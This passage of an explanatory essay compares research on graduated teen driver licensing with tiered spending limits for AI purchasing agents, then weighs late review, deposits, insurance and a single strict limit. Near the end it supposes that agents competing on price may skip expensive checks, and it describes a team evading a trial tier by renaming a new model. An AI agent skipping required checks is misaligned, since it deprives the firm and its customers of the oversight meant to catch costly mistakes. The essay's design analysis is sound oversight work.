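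Estimates for fatal crashes in the United States also vary. NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011) puts the reduction among 16- and 17-year-olds at 8% to 14%. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* reports a rate 30% lower among 15- to 17-year-olds in states with laws rated good than in states with laws rated poor. It used drivers aged 30 to 59 in the same states as a comparison group to account for other changes, such as safer cars. The first figure measures the effect of having a programme, while the second measures the difference between strong and weak laws.

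#### More deaths at 18

*Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) also covers teenagers old enough to be exempt from the restrictions, using quarterly figures from all 50 states and the District of Columbia between 1986 and 2007. According to *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*, from UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, the programmes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12% more among 18-year-olds. The 26% figure applies to states with strict programmes, according to HCPLive's *Limitations for teen drivers effective at 16 but not at 18*.

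MDedge reports that graduated driver licensing was associated with an estimated 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-olds and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds since the first programme began in 1996. The increase at 18 would offset about four-fifths of the reduction at 16. Masten told HCPLive that "we do save some lives overall, but not nearly what we thought".

Nobody knows for certain why this happened. Some experts suspect that teenagers wait until they are 18 to get a licence, because most states' restrictions no longer apply to them then, as *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* explains. Those drivers could start with less supervised practice than the programmes require. The restrictions may also leave some teenagers with too little experience of driving at night or with friends, so they have to learn to do so later.

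*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) fits the first explanation. Among 136,643 people aged 16 to 24, applicants under 18, who had to complete driver education and follow the graduated rules, did better in the licence examination than older applicants, who were exempt. But people who apply at 16 may differ from those who wait, so the training might not fully explain the difference in results.

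Australian states typically apply graduated driver licensing rules to everyone under 25, so people have much less to gain by waiting a year or two to get a licence. Queensland tightened its rules in 2007 and required learners to complete 100 hours of supervised driving (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018, *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*).

### What carries over to software

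Limits reduce losses while they apply, almost by definition. A firm that counts only the losses in the trial tier would therefore overrate its scheme, just as a study of 16-year-olds alone would overrate graduated licensing because it would miss the increase at 18. The firm should also count the faults that appear in the months after each promotion.

People may also get around limits that depend on an agent's age rather than on evidence. A team that wants to skip the four-week trial tier could install a new model under the name of an agent that already has high limits. The firm can prevent this by attaching the record to the model version instead of the account.

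The supervised hours in Queensland suggest a way to avoid the other possible cause of the increase. The firm should see the agent's laptop orders as well as its cable orders from the first week, and a person should approve each laptop order.

The comparison with teenage drivers fails in one important respect, because teenagers improve with practice and age, while an agent doesn't necessarily get better at buying chairs with practice. Unless it keeps useful notes or someone corrects its instructions, it will make the same kind of mistake in the tenth week as in the first. Time in a low tier is useful mainly because the firm learns about the agent. If the firm can learn the same things faster, for example by replaying 300 old requests in an afternoon, it has less reason to wait.

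Software agents also differ from drivers in how thoroughly they can be tested and how suddenly they can change. A firm can test an agent on 10,000 simulated orders, but a state can't test a 16-year-old on that scale before issuing a licence. An agent can also change overnight when its vendor replaces the model, so the purchasing agent's schedule includes resets that graduated licensing doesn't need.

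### Alternatives to tiers

#### Review afterwards

The firm could let every agent buy freely up to a cap and check the purchases later. How well this works depends on what the firm can still save when it finds a mistake. Suppose it loses 80% of the price if nobody notices a bad purchase. If somebody does notice, the firm returns the item at the costs worked out earlier, $21 for a cable and $255 for a laptop:

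| Item | Lost if nobody notices | Lost if the firm returns it | Saved by noticing late | Share of what an early catch would save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 cable | $32 | $21 | $11 | 34% |
| $1,500 laptop | $1,200 | $255 | $945 | 79% |

Late review therefore saves more of the money on the expensive item, as long as the supplier accepts returns. The reviewer can also inspect the delivered laptop rather than a description of it, and nobody has to wait for an answer. Late review is better than a tier system for returnable goods that people need quickly. However, it is useless for bank transfers, and the firm needs enough cash to cover mistakes until the refunds arrive.

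#### Deposits and insurance

A deposit moves the loss to the people who supply the agent. In the version Tomašev and colleagues describe, the supplier puts money in escrow before the work starts. The work counts as successful unless the customer objects within a set period and deposits a matching amount. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides who gets the money.

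Letting customers dispute an agent's purchases can work better than tiers when the agent comes from an unfamiliar vendor, because the customer doesn't have to estimate how often the agent fails. But the dispute period has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a fault. A 14-day period wouldn't cover an unwanted subscription that first appears on the next monthly statement. Disputes also take staff time, so few firms would dispute a $40 cable purchase.

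Tomašev and colleagues suggest insurance for damage that other safeguards don't prevent. An insurer would lack the same data as the firm, so it might set its premium at the highest plausible loss on the purchasing agent's $5,800 of weekly spending. After 60 clean purchases, when up to 5% could still go wrong, the premium would be $232 a week, most of the $290 that the firm gains by using the agent. After 300 clean purchases, it would be about $46. The premium would fall as the record grew, much as a limit rises in a tier system, but the agent could do all its work from the start.

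Insurance is most attractive for rare losses that are too large for one firm to bear. It works less well if thousands of customers use agents built on the same model, because one fault could produce claims from all of them in the same week. An insured firm also has less reason to check its agent's purchases, so an insurer would probably insist on a spending cap anyway.

#### One strict limit for every agent

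The simplest alternative is to give every agent the same low limits permanently, say $100 per purchase and $330 a day. A vendor then gains nothing by renaming an agent, and an attacker gains nothing by building up a good record. The firm doesn't need to change the limits when the model changes, although it should still test the new model.

Using the single limit instead of graduated permission would cost the firm in the running example little. Under graduated permission, the main change for an agent with a good record is that it can buy chairs alone, which spares a reviewer eight requests a week, or $16. If 1% of the chair orders are bad and the reviewer would have caught half of those, giving up the reviews costs $6.40 a week. The net gain is $9.60 a week, or about 14 minutes of staff time. If calculating the agent's plausible loss every Monday and approving its promotions takes longer than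 that, the firm would do better with the single limit.

With ten such agents, the gain would be $96 a week, and the firm could calculate the plausible losses for all of them in one spreadsheet, so tiers would probably be worth the trouble. Tiers would also be worth more if a delayed order stopped people from working, or if most of the agents' purchases fell between the strict limit and the amount the firm could afford to lose.

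A marketplace might need a strict limit even if it uses tiers. Agents that compete on price and speed have a reason to skip expensive checks, and customers with little money may end up with the least reliable agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want compulsory checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions. A good record could still earn an agent a higher limit, but it wouldn't exempt the agent from those checks.
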